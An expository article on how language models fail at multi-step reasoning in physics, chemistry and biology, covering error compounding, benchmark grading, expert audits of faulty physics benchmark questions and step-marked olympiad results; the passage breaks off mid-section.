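# Where Language Models Fail at Multi-Step Reasoning in Physics, Chemistry and Biology

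## What a multi-step science problem asks of a language model

A language model is a program trained on text that produces its answers one piece of text at a time. Since 2023, researchers have tested these models on problems in physics, chemistry and biology, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with reference answers. A recurring complaint, as *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts it, is that language models "still struggle with multi-step causal chains and domain-specific constraints". *STEMVerse* cites a survey of reasoning models and a conceptual review from the journal *Current Psychology* for this claim. Its own experiments cover only open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which are much smaller than frontier models, the strongest available at a given time.

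Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define a failure as any response that departs significantly from logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. This definition covers both misunderstanding the question and dropping a minus sign, so analyzing errors in science problems requires finer categories.

### A block, a slope and a spring

A 2 kg block starts from rest on a 30° slope and slides 1.5 m before it meets a spring that lies along the slope. The coefficient of kinetic friction between the block and the slope is 0.2, and the spring's stiffness is 400 newtons per metre. How far does the block compress the spring at most?

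The solver has to begin by turning the words into a situation. The block is still on the slope while it squeezes the spring, so it goes on descending, and friction goes on acting, over the compression as well as over the 1.5 m. "Greatest" picks out the moment when the block stops. The question states neither fact. Next comes the choice of principle, and energy is the convenient one: what gravity supplies, less what friction turns into heat, ends up in the spring. Write F for the net force down the slope before contact, mg(sin θ − μ cos θ), which is 6.41 newtons here. With d for the 1.5 m, k for the stiffness and x for the compression,

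F(d + x) = ½kx²

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive root is

x = [F + √(F² + 2kFd)] / k

or about 0.236 m. Some quick checks remain. F/k is newtons divided by newtons per metre, which gives metres, as it should. A stiffer spring gives a smaller x. If friction exactly balances gravity, F is zero and so is x. The other root, −0.204 m, would have the block stretching a spring to which nothing attaches it.

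A setup error is a mistake in reading the problem, choosing the principle or building the model of the situation. A solver who forgets that the block keeps descending as it compresses the spring writes Fd = ½kx², makes no further mistakes, and gets 0.219 m, about 7% too low. A solver who looks for the point where the forces balance gets 0.016 m, which is where the block moves fastest. An execution error is a mistake in algebra, arithmetic or signs after a correct setup, such as a slip in the quadratic formula. Some mistakes are hard to classify, and a marker could count a missing ½ in the spring energy as either type.

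The problem also contains a causal chain, in which each event or quantity brings about the next. Gravity speeds the block up, the moving block compresses the spring, and the spring's growing push stops the block. The energy method lets a solver skip most of these steps. Biology problems seldom have a similar shortcut. If a drug blocks a receptor that switches on an enzyme, and the enzyme restrains a gene, the solver must get the direction of every link right to predict the drug's effect on the gene.

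A correct answer must also obey domain constraints, which are rules of the science. In physics, the spring cannot store more energy than the block lost on its way down. In chemistry, a reaction equation must show the same number of atoms of each element on both sides. In biology, the cell reads a gene's message three letters at a time, so a prediction about a one-letter deletion must shift the grouping of every letter after it. *EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, builds such rules into the program that generates its questions, which checks, for instance, that no wave travels faster than light. Checking these constraints rules out only some wrong answers. The mistaken 0.219 m, for example, has the right units and does not exceed the energy limit.

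### Working written out as text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. It produces that working as it does any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from all the text so far, including its own earlier lines. If line four gives a force as 6.41 newtons, line nine can use that figure whether or not it is correct. An early mistake can therefore spoil everything after it, even if every later step is a valid inference. Researchers who marked Olympiad physics solutions step by step have measured where the first mistake tends to occur.

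Earlier errors can also make some models more likely to make new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They counted a new addition as correct if it followed from the previous total, even a wrong one, but accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose. The drop was no smaller in larger models. Reasoning models were largely unaffected, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single answer, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

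### How errors compound

If each of n steps is right with probability p, then all of them are right with probability pⁿ. Ten steps at 95% give about 0.60, and twenty steps at 98% give about 0.67. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the formula holds exactly when the steps fail independently and the final answer is right only if every step is. Under the formula, a model succeeds half the time on problems of ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 14 steps at 95%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Once p is already high, a small gain in accuracy per step therefore greatly increases the length a model can handle, a point that Sinha and colleagues stress. Others have used the formula to argue that language models must fail at long answers. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace that argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun.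 Its standard example is an answer of a hundred steps at 99%, which is entirely right only 37% of the time.

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the decay by varying only the number of steps in each task, from 5 to 50. In one task a model tracked numbers on a small grid through rotations and shifts. In another it updated seven variables by rule. In a third it tracked alliances and rivalries among ten parties, where each new tie implies others. The researchers ran 6,000 trials on five models and fitted a single p to each model on each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted p of 0.987 on the seven-variable task. Its accuracy there fell from 98% at five steps to 55% at fifty, close to the 52% that the formula gives. On the alliances task its accuracy was 35% at five steps and 5% at ten, and the other four models did worse. The formula fits those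 results badly, since the fitted p of 0.863 predicts 48% at five steps.

The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Chapra and colleagues name the absence of reasoning models as the study's main limitation. The tasks also contain no science. The benchmark is good evidence that performance declines with depth in roughly this way, but poor evidence of how much depth a late-2026 model can handle.

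The formula can mislead even where it fits, because steps differ in difficulty. Suppose a solver gets nine of ten steps right 99.9% of the time and the other right 60% of the time. Its chance of a fully correct solution is about 0.59, almost the same as for a solver that gets every step right 95% of the time. But nearly all of the first solver's errors occur at the one hard step, such as noticing that the block keeps descending, while the second solver's errors can occur anywhere. Arbuzov and colleagues propose replacing the single error rate with two, a high one for the few pieces of text the argument depends on and a very low one for the rest. They argue from existing studies and made no new measurements, so the two rates still need to be estimated.

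Errors also tend to cluster: Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. Chapra and colleagues infer from such clustering that real decay must be faster than pⁿ, but that does not follow, because a solution with one error is already wrong and further errors don't change that. If p is an average over all steps, clustering makes pⁿ underestimate the success rate. For example, if 95% of the steps in a hundred ten-step solutions are right and all the wrong steps are in the same five solutions, 95 solutions succeed, while the formula predicts 60.

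Accuracy would decay faster if the error rate per step rose with length even when every earlier step was correct, and there is some evidence that it does. On puzzles that require a sequence of rearrangements, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78% at a depth of ten moves and 34% at thirty. With a constant error rate per move, it would have solved 47% at thirty. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start when the record of earlier turns contained no errors.

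Finally, the formula assumes that no mistake is ever repaired, but a model can notice a wrong line and replace it. Correction can also come from outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks and just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate run of a model and sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. The system finished without an error, using fairly small models that were not reasoning models. By their worst-case formula, a lead of three votes raises the accuracy of a step from 95% to 99.98%, and ten such steps then all succeed more than 99.8% of the time. The method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If most samples leave out the block's continued descent,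 the vote will settle on 0.219 m.

### How benchmarks are marked

Most benchmarks report a final-answer score, the share of problems whose last line matches the reference answer. A program can do the matching by rule, for example by accepting any number within a set tolerance. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of college problems, allows 5%, while *EngChain* (Gull and colleagues) allows 1%. If the spring in the block problem were ten times stiffer, a solver who forgot the extra descent would get 0.0693 m instead of the correct 0.0709 m. SciBench's rule would accept that answer and EngChain's would reject it, though the setup error is the same as in the original problem. A model can also make a mistake and still reach the correct answer. In the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, 14.5% of the correct final answers followed at least one wrong intermediate step.

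Exact matching is unreliable when the answer is a formula or a sentence, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. A judge can recognise the same result in a different form, but it can also be wrong. Chapra and colleagues used a fixed program instead so that they would not have to defend a judge's reliability too.

A process score grades the steps of a solution, regardless of the final answer. *ChemArgus* (2026) notes that no chemistry benchmark reports where a solution went wrong, and a process score could fill that gap. But it can also penalise valid steps that differ from the reference solution. Gull and colleagues compared each step of a model's solution with the steps of a worked reference, and required a similar meaning and an intermediate number within 2%. Across eleven models, the best final-answer score was 63% and the best process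 score was 19%, which they interpreted as models being right for the wrong reasons. They then had an LLM judge review 4,118 steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to match, and it classed 74% as valid alternatives. Of the 1,072 steps it classed as errors, 59% were conceptual, roughly meaning that the problem was set up wrongly, and 14% were calculation slips. Nobody had yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human markers, so these proportions are provisional.

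Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, evaluators often run it several times. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both mean@4, the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of the four. A model with an 80% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would have a mean@4 of about 80% and a pass@4 above 99%. Mean@4 estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, and pass@4 shows how many problems the model can solve given several tries, but neither shows how often every attempt succeeds. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific software agents, reports that GPT-5 met the paper's standard in at least one of three runs with probability 0.99, and in all three with probability 0.54. All of these scores are reliable only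 if the questions and reference answers are sound. When Ansari and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks, most of the apparent failures they examined came from the questions or the marking.

### Where the claim came from

SciBench, an early and influential benchmark, tested seven models on 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics, each with a single number as its answer. The best score, 43.22%, came from GPT-4 when it wrote Python code for its calculations. Two students annotated 112 errors by GPT-3.5, and the researchers used these to list ten skills the model might lack, including calculation, causal reasoning, spatial perception and the ability to break a problem into parts. They then had GPT-3.5 itself sort the remaining errors by missing skill, and human checkers rejected about a fifth of its classifications. When the prompt asked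 for step-by-step working, the share of errors attributed to calculation fell from 29.0% to 13.6%, while the share attributed to causal reasoning rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. Part of that rise reflects the smaller share of calculation errors, since the shares must add up to 100%.

Early trials with tools gave mixed results. Python raised GPT-4's score from 30.36% to 43.22% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 39.45% to 28.47%, and the mathematical language Wolfram lowered Claude 2's. One chemistry problem shows how a tool can replace one kind of error with another. It asked for the ratio of the energy a warm body radiates at one wavelength to the energy it radiates at another. GPT-4 wrote the correct formula when it worked in words, but got the arithmetic wrong. When it used Python, the arithmetic was exact, but it put a wavelength on the wrong side of the fraction and its answer was too large by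 a factor of about 10⁴⁹. Code interpreters, which run a model's program and return the output, have since become routine. The seven models date from 2023, and later ones have long since surpassed them.

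## Expert re-marking of six physics benchmarks

CritPt is a benchmark of 71 physics challenges, each resembling a small research project. More than 50 physicists wrote them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and kept them unpublished so that the answers could not appear in training data. When the strongest models solved barely 10% in early results, the news site The Decoder concluded that models lacked the rigour, creativity and precision for open-ended physics. By September 2026 GPT-5.6-Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, had reached 32.3%. Physicists who used such models in their own work reported much better results. Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, had physicists review the questions and answers behind the low scores on CritPt and five other benchmarks to find out which impression was right.

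### The benchmarks, the models and the cases

Three of the six benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate courses, PHYBench runs from high-school problems to the Physics Olympiad, and PRISM-Physics covers more advanced material. Their sources are public, so the models may have trained on some of the questions. Experts wrote the other three, HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, from scratch. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a 2,500-question exam from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. The team used only text questions with a definite final answer, and took 100 questions from each of the three public-source benchmarks.

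The main models were GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three answered the public-source questions without tools. On the three expert-written benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 worked inside coding agents, programs that let a model run code and use other tools. Gemini had no tools, so its lower scores on these benchmarks are not directly comparable with theirs.

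Because checking every answer would have taken too long, the team reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. The model had up to five attempts at each HLE-Physics and PHYBench question, and one accepted answer excluded the question from review. It had one attempt at each question in the other two benchmarks. This left 250 of 502 questions. Physics PhD students read each problem with its reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, then labeled each case as a model error (a wrong answer to a sound question), a grader error (a right answer marked wrong) or a benchmark error (a faulty question or reference answer).

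Specialists checked all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 of the 70 CritPt challenges on the public leaderboard, regardless of what the model had answered. The team lacked experts for the other 14 challenges. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the specialists solved those problems themselves. They tried to repair faulty questions in these two benchmarks, whereas the team dropped faulty questions from the other four.

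| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | – | 21 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | – | 30 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases, about 6%, were model errors. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the cases include every faulty question the specialists found, even if GPT-5.6-Sol's answer had matched the reference. These two rows contain no grader errors because the team had no original question-by-question marks for them. The other four rows count only rejected answers, and 12 of those 250 (4.8%) were model errors.

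### A right answer marked wrong

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls, each of weight P, sit on a smooth floor so that they touch. A rope runs around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth identical ball sits on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball's centre to each lower one makes an angle φ with the vertical for which tan φ = 1/√2. Each lower ball carries a third of the top ball's weight, and the top ball therefore pushes it outwards with a horizontal force of (P/3) tan φ = P/(3√2). The two stretches of rope that leave a ball are 60° apart and pull it inwards with 2T cos 30° = √3 T. The forces balance when

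T = P/(3√6)

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. PHYBench's reference is √6P/18, and multiplying the top and bottom of the model's expression by √6 produces exactly that:

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

Both come to about 0.136P. PHYBench marks answers with Expression Edit Distance, a program that compares the form of two formulas, and the model's answer got a score of zero.

A similar failure on PRISM-Physics involved a problem about a diver slowing down in water. The model's depth formula contained (bV₀/m)t where the reference had bV₀t/m, and the student reviewer noted that the two were identical. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use rule-based grading, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. UGPhysics, which adds an LLM judge to its rules, accounts for only three. Ansari and colleagues also counted a PHYBench answer as right only if it got full marks. PHYBench reports a partial-credit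 score as well, which can hide rejections of this kind.

### Faulty questions and faulty references

Some reference answers were wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and its reference answer is −√2. But 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be either. The reviewer traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic and obtained 2 − √2, which was also the model's answer.

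Other questions could not be answered from the information given. A PRISM-Physics item asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient and was marked wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

Missing conventions are a milder fault. CritPt's challenge 44 asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet, without giving the formula for its energy. Physicists write such formulas either with Pauli matrices or with spin operators half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialist repaired the question by adding the formula. Reviewers were to count a missing assumption as a benchmark error only if a reader could not infer it from the question.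 Two competent physicists could disagree about that. Two student reviewers independently labelled 196 of the 250 rejected answers and gave different labels to 56, which a third reviewer settled.

### Scores before and after correction

The team re-ran the models on the repaired or retained questions. One LLM judge marked the answers for all six benchmarks, using instructions adapted from HLE. The scores below are averages over four attempts (mean@4), except for the original CritPt scores, which average five attempts and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

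| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
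| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

Faulty marking can change how models rank as well as their scores. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked last of the three models before correction and first after it.

These rises have different causes and deserve different amounts of trust. The cause is clearest on CMT-Benchmark, where the judge stayed the same and the team dropped only one question. GPT-5.6-Sol went from about 30 right answers per run to about 43, so the repairs to questions and references must account for nearly all of the gain. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of right answers also rose steeply (from 13 to 70 on PRISM-Physics), mainly because the new judge recognised equivalent formulas.

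On HLE-Physics, by contrast, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 96 right answers out of 202 before the correction and about 91 out of 116 after it. The whole rise from 47.3% to 78.7% comes from removing 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. The corrected score therefore depends on the judgement that those 86 were faulty. Ansari and colleagues reply that the dropped questions were not simply the ones the model couldn't do, because it often solved them correctly and was marked wrong because the reference answer was bad. In 13 HLE-Physics cases, however, one reviewer had blamed the question and the other the model. Counting all 13 as sound questions that the model got wrong would lower the corrected score to about 71%.

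The rise on CritPt is the largest of the expert-written benchmarks and the hardest to interpret, because the set of questions, the reference answers, the judge and the tools all changed at once. Repairs to the questions explain little of the rise. With the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges that the specialists reviewed. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, twice the official figure. Tools are part of the explanation, since Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page describes runs without an agent program, while the team gave GPT-5.6-Sol one. But tools cannot explain all of the rise, because Gemini's score tripled without them. That leaves the reference answers and the marking. The specialists could use AI tools to derive their own references, which might have biased some of them towards the models' answers, although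 the specialists had to verify the results themselves.

Press reports made the change look even larger. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) compared the original 32% on CritPt with 94.4% on the corrected set, but the 94.4% is pass@4. The mean@4, which is comparable to the original score, is 87.5%.

Weaker models also gained from the corrections, but they did not catch up with the frontier models. The team tested three open-weight models on the corrected expert-written sets. On CritPt, Kimi K3 scored 66.7%, GLM-5.3-Flash 40.3% and Qwen3.8-27B, which had no tools, 28.2%. On HLE-Physics, they scored 72.8%, 51.1% and 38.8% respectively. Only a few frontier models of 2026 have near-perfect physics scores, and a mid-sized model such as Qwen3.8-27B still fails most of the questions on two of the three sets, even with every known fault removed.

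### What GPT-5.6-Sol still got wrong

GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 corrected questions, 19 of which were in HLE-Physics. The team described three patterns of failure on these questions, none of which is an algebra error.

The model sometimes answered a slightly different question from the one asked. An HLE-Physics problem concerns vacuum diagrams, drawings that stand for terms in a quantum calculation. Physicists divide each diagram's contribution by a whole number called its symmetry factor, and the problem asks for the sum of these factors. All four attempts found the correct factors of 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists usually need the sum of reciprocals next, which may be why the model gave it. The error is not clear-cut, because physicists sometimes say that a diagram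 "has a symmetry factor of 1/2" and mean the reciprocal. In a clearer example, a PHYBench problem on light passing through two slits rules out one wavelength, and all four attempts used it anyway.

In other cases the model proved a result for most of the allowed situations and overlooked the rest. One CMT-Benchmark question involves electrons that can hop between the sites of a lattice, and the model had to determine, among other things, whether the system is superconducting. The question allows the hopping strength t to be zero. Electrons can still form pairs at t = 0, but they cannot move between sites, so no current flows and the system does not superconduct. The model accepted the claim that the system superconducts in all four attempts. On a CritPt challenge, it treated certain quantities that describe how particles respond to light as if they had no complex phase, again in all four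 attempts. This removed terms that can reverse the sign of the predicted result.

The model also applied correct results where their conditions failed. When a shell explodes in flight, its centre of mass continues along the original path because the explosion's forces cancel out. All four attempts at an HLE-Physics problem used this standard textbook result to relate the fragments' landing points. But the result holds only while gravity is the only outside force on the fragments, so it fails once one of them hits the ground.

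A made-up example shows the size of the mistake. A shell is flying horizontally at 50 m/s, 80 m above the ground, and gravity is 10 m/s². If it stayed whole, it would land after 4 seconds, 200 m ahead. Suppose instead that it splits into equal halves, one gaining 30 m/s upward and the other 30 m/s downward, while both keep their forward speed. The lower half lands after 2 seconds, 100 m ahead, and the upper half after 8 seconds, 400 m ahead. The midpoint of the two landing places is 250 m ahead, but using the centre-of-mass argument gives 200 m.

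All of these are setup errors, like the one in the block problem. They tended to recur on every attempt, so sampling more answers and taking a vote would not have removed them. The team offers the patterns as a starting point for designing new benchmarks but does not count how many of the 45 misses fall under each.

### What the 6% leaves out

The 19 cases in 308 are 6% of the audited cases, not GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate. Its failure rate on sound questions was higher. On the corrected HLE-Physics set, 21% of its attempts were still wrong, as were about 13% on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

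The way the team picked its cases explains part of the gap. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, reviewers saw a question only if the model had failed every attempt. The model is marked wrong every time if the reference answer is wrong, but on a sound question that it solves 60% of the time, it fails five attempts in a row only about 1% of the time. The selection therefore kept nearly all the faulty questions and filtered out most of the model's occasional mistakes. Those mistakes show up in the corrected HLE-Physics scores, where GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91% of the questions at least once but only 79% on an average attempt. PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics did not have this filter, and reviewers found only one model error among 96 rejected answers there, so the low share of model errors is probably real for exercises drawn from public sources.

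The labelling also favoured the model, because reviewers recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was faulty, even if the model had also reasoned badly. In 22 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer had chosen "model error" and the other had not. Even if all 22 had been labelled model errors, there would have been at most 34 model errors among the 250 rejected answers, or 14%. The students saw AI-written preliminary reviews and may have relied on them. No one audited the 252 answers that the original graders had accepted, so any wrong answers among them still count as right.

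The audit covers only final answers, so a model that reaches P/(3√6) by a bad argument would pass. PRISM-Physics can also mark the steps of a solution, but the team did not use that feature. PhysElite, a benchmark of Olympiad problems that does mark steps, still reports low scores.

### Chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts found HLE's answers unreliable in chemistry and biology before they did in physics. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked all 321 of the exam's text-only questions in those two subjects, using one of its own agents and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI later ran its own checks and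 found an error rate of 18%.

Part of the problem was how the makers of Humanity's Last Exam chose questions. They wanted questions that the frontier models of the day could not answer, and a question with a wrong reference answer passes that test automatically, because a correct response will not match it. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all of the faulty questions and a fifth of the sound ones, so the faulty share rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19), or 21%. Careful review could have caught the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. FutureHouse has since released a smaller, vetted set of the questions.

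If 30% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect chemist would score about 70%, and a low score on the exam's chemistry questions is weak evidence of poor chemical reasoning. The Yale-led team faulted 86 of 202 HLE-Physics questions, or 43%, and reviewed only those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Its standard was broader than FutureHouse's because it counted ambiguity as a fault. FutureHouse would presumably have put many of the ambiguous questions in the 20% it classed as depending on interpretation.

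### Other corrections, and newer models

Anthropic corrected CritPt separately for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. Outside or in-house experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements because of ambiguities, missing information or typing errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 marked 16 attempts per problem. Ansari and colleagues give Fable 5.1's average on this version as 88.4%. Anthropic used one of its own models to mark another, so the marking was not neutral, and the questions, judge and model all differ from those in the Yale-led audit. Still, the two groups separately found faults in roughly four in ten CritPt questions, and both obtained scores near 88%.

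The CritPt team has since issued a revised version, CritPt v2. Seven frontier models solved 30 of its 70 questions on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped those and now scores models on the other 40, giving them a Python code tool. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on this harder subset, GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If GPT-6 Astra also solves the 30 easier questions, its score on all of CritPt v2 is about 84%. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 32% on the original CritPt, according to *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026), an essay by one of the Yale physicists who led the audit. This is good support for the audit's reading of CritPt, because the new scores come from the CritPt team's grading server and not from references that the Yale-led team derived.

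The old version is still in use, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 35.7%, only about three points above GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the original questions. Frontier models score far higher on corrected questions, but a reader who saw only the original leaderboard would conclude that the models' progress in physics had stalled.

HLE also has a refined successor, the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond, which covers all subjects. Artificial Analysis reports 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models scored 78% on the half that tests reasoning, but on the half that tests knowledge, Opus 5.5 scored 58% and Astra 50%. At least on this exam, the best models of late 2026 make more errors because they lack knowledge than because they fail at reasoning, although the two halves may not be equally hard in other respects.

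### Physics without a set question

Every benchmark here gives the model a finished question, but much of the work in research is deciding what to ask and what to ignore. The audit reports a very different result for that kind of task. Agent programs of the type that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics fully solved none of the several open problems in theoretical physics they were given, and they made much less progress than similar agents had made in mathematics. The audit doesn't list the problems or give the agents' running time, so this is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, though it is more credible because the audit argues that the models are better than their scores. Sous describes the same limits from daily use, writing that over a long research project the models "still drift, make inconsistent choices, forget previously established work" and often cannot find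 the next useful step, even when they know the techniques it requires.

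## Olympiad solutions marked step by step

The Yale-led audit checked only final answers. Organisers of science olympiads, which are contests for secondary-school students, publish marking schemes that award points for each step of a solution, as well as the best contestants' scores. Two studies from August 2026 marked models' solutions to olympiad problems step by step. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 29.45 points out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), on which the best student earned 29.2. In the other, no model solved more than 33.7% of a large set of olympiad-level physics problems.

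### Thirteen contests and their marking schemes

The high score comes from *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses thirteen contest papers, of which seven are in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology. They include IPhO and the International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO) for 2025 and 2026, the International Biology Olympiad (IBO) for 2023, and national contests from China, India and the United States. Former olympiad medallists checked the digital copies for missing text, misplaced figures and wrong point totals.

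The biology paper has an answer key, so a program can mark it. For physics and chemistry, an LLM judge compares the model's solution with the official solution and marking scheme and awards points item by item. To test the judge, two physics medallists and two chemistry medallists marked five models' answers to the 2025 physics and chemistry papers. Two versions of the judge, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within one point of the medallists' total on all ten scripts. The team had tuned the judge using the medallists' reasons for those same marks, so it may agree less closely on new scripts. Agreement is already weaker for drawings of molecules. On 50 such items, four judge models gave at least half a point too much on 5, 8, 9 and 21 items respectively.

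Marking the steps changes scores a good deal. On one item of the 2025 physics paper, GPT-5 got the theory right but read the value from the wrong point on the correct curve. It earned 0.3 of the 0.5 points, while marking only the final answer would have given it none. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of physics olympiads, measured the effect on a whole exam. A human expert gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.8 points on the 2024 IPhO paper. An LLM judge gave it 24.6 when following the marking scheme and 18.8 when looking only at the answers.

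### Scores against the human medal lines

Zhao and colleagues ran fourteen models, all released between December 2025 and May 2026. Three of the papers have human results for comparison.

| Paper (full marks) | Best human | Gold line | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2025 (30) | 29.2 | 23.4 | 29.45 | 22.29 | 22.08 |
| Chemistry 2025 (60) | 57.1 | 36.6 | 48.95 | 44.49 | 35.77 |
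| Biology 2023 (453) | 395.4 | 354.7 | 431 | 407 | 415 |

Seven of the fourteen models beat the best human in biology, while in chemistry the best model was eight points short. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of a quarter of a point in physics is too small to mean much, because the same model scored 27.30 on the same exam paper in another part of the study, and six judge models marking one fixed set of physics answers gave totals from 27.75 to 29.75. There is better evidence that the best systems are close to full marks in physics. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes an agent that got everything right, after earlier systems had reached gold level with scores between 71.7% and 78.3%.

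A real IPhO medal also depends on an experimental exam, worth 20 of the 50 points, which no model sat. Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (2025) reports that the student with the best theory score, Tong Pengyu, came second overall. The gold line for theory alone can also be set in different ways. Yu and colleagues put it at 19.7, the lowest theory score of any gold medallist, and by that line GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would both have won gold. The 23.4 in the table must follow some other rule, since 16 of the 37 gold medallists scored 22.7 or less on theory.

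All fourteen models came out after the 2025 paper, so they may have trained on it. The 2026 IPhO paper is a better test because all the models were already available when students sat it on 8 July 2026. Six of them scored 29.75 out of 30. Zhao and colleagues caution that a company can update a model without changing its name, so the release dates don't prove that the models hadn't seen the questions. They also changed the numbers in some older problems. Three models gave the answer to the new version in 69 of 72 trials and never gave the original answer. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the high scores.

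### Solving the whole problem or one part at a time

An olympiad problem has many parts, and later parts often use the results of earlier ones. The three problems in the 2026 IPhO paper have 23 parts in total. In one-shot solving, the model receives a whole problem and writes one complete solution. In interleaved solving, it receives the parts one at a time and answers each before seeing the next, with the earlier parts and its own uncorrected answers still in view.

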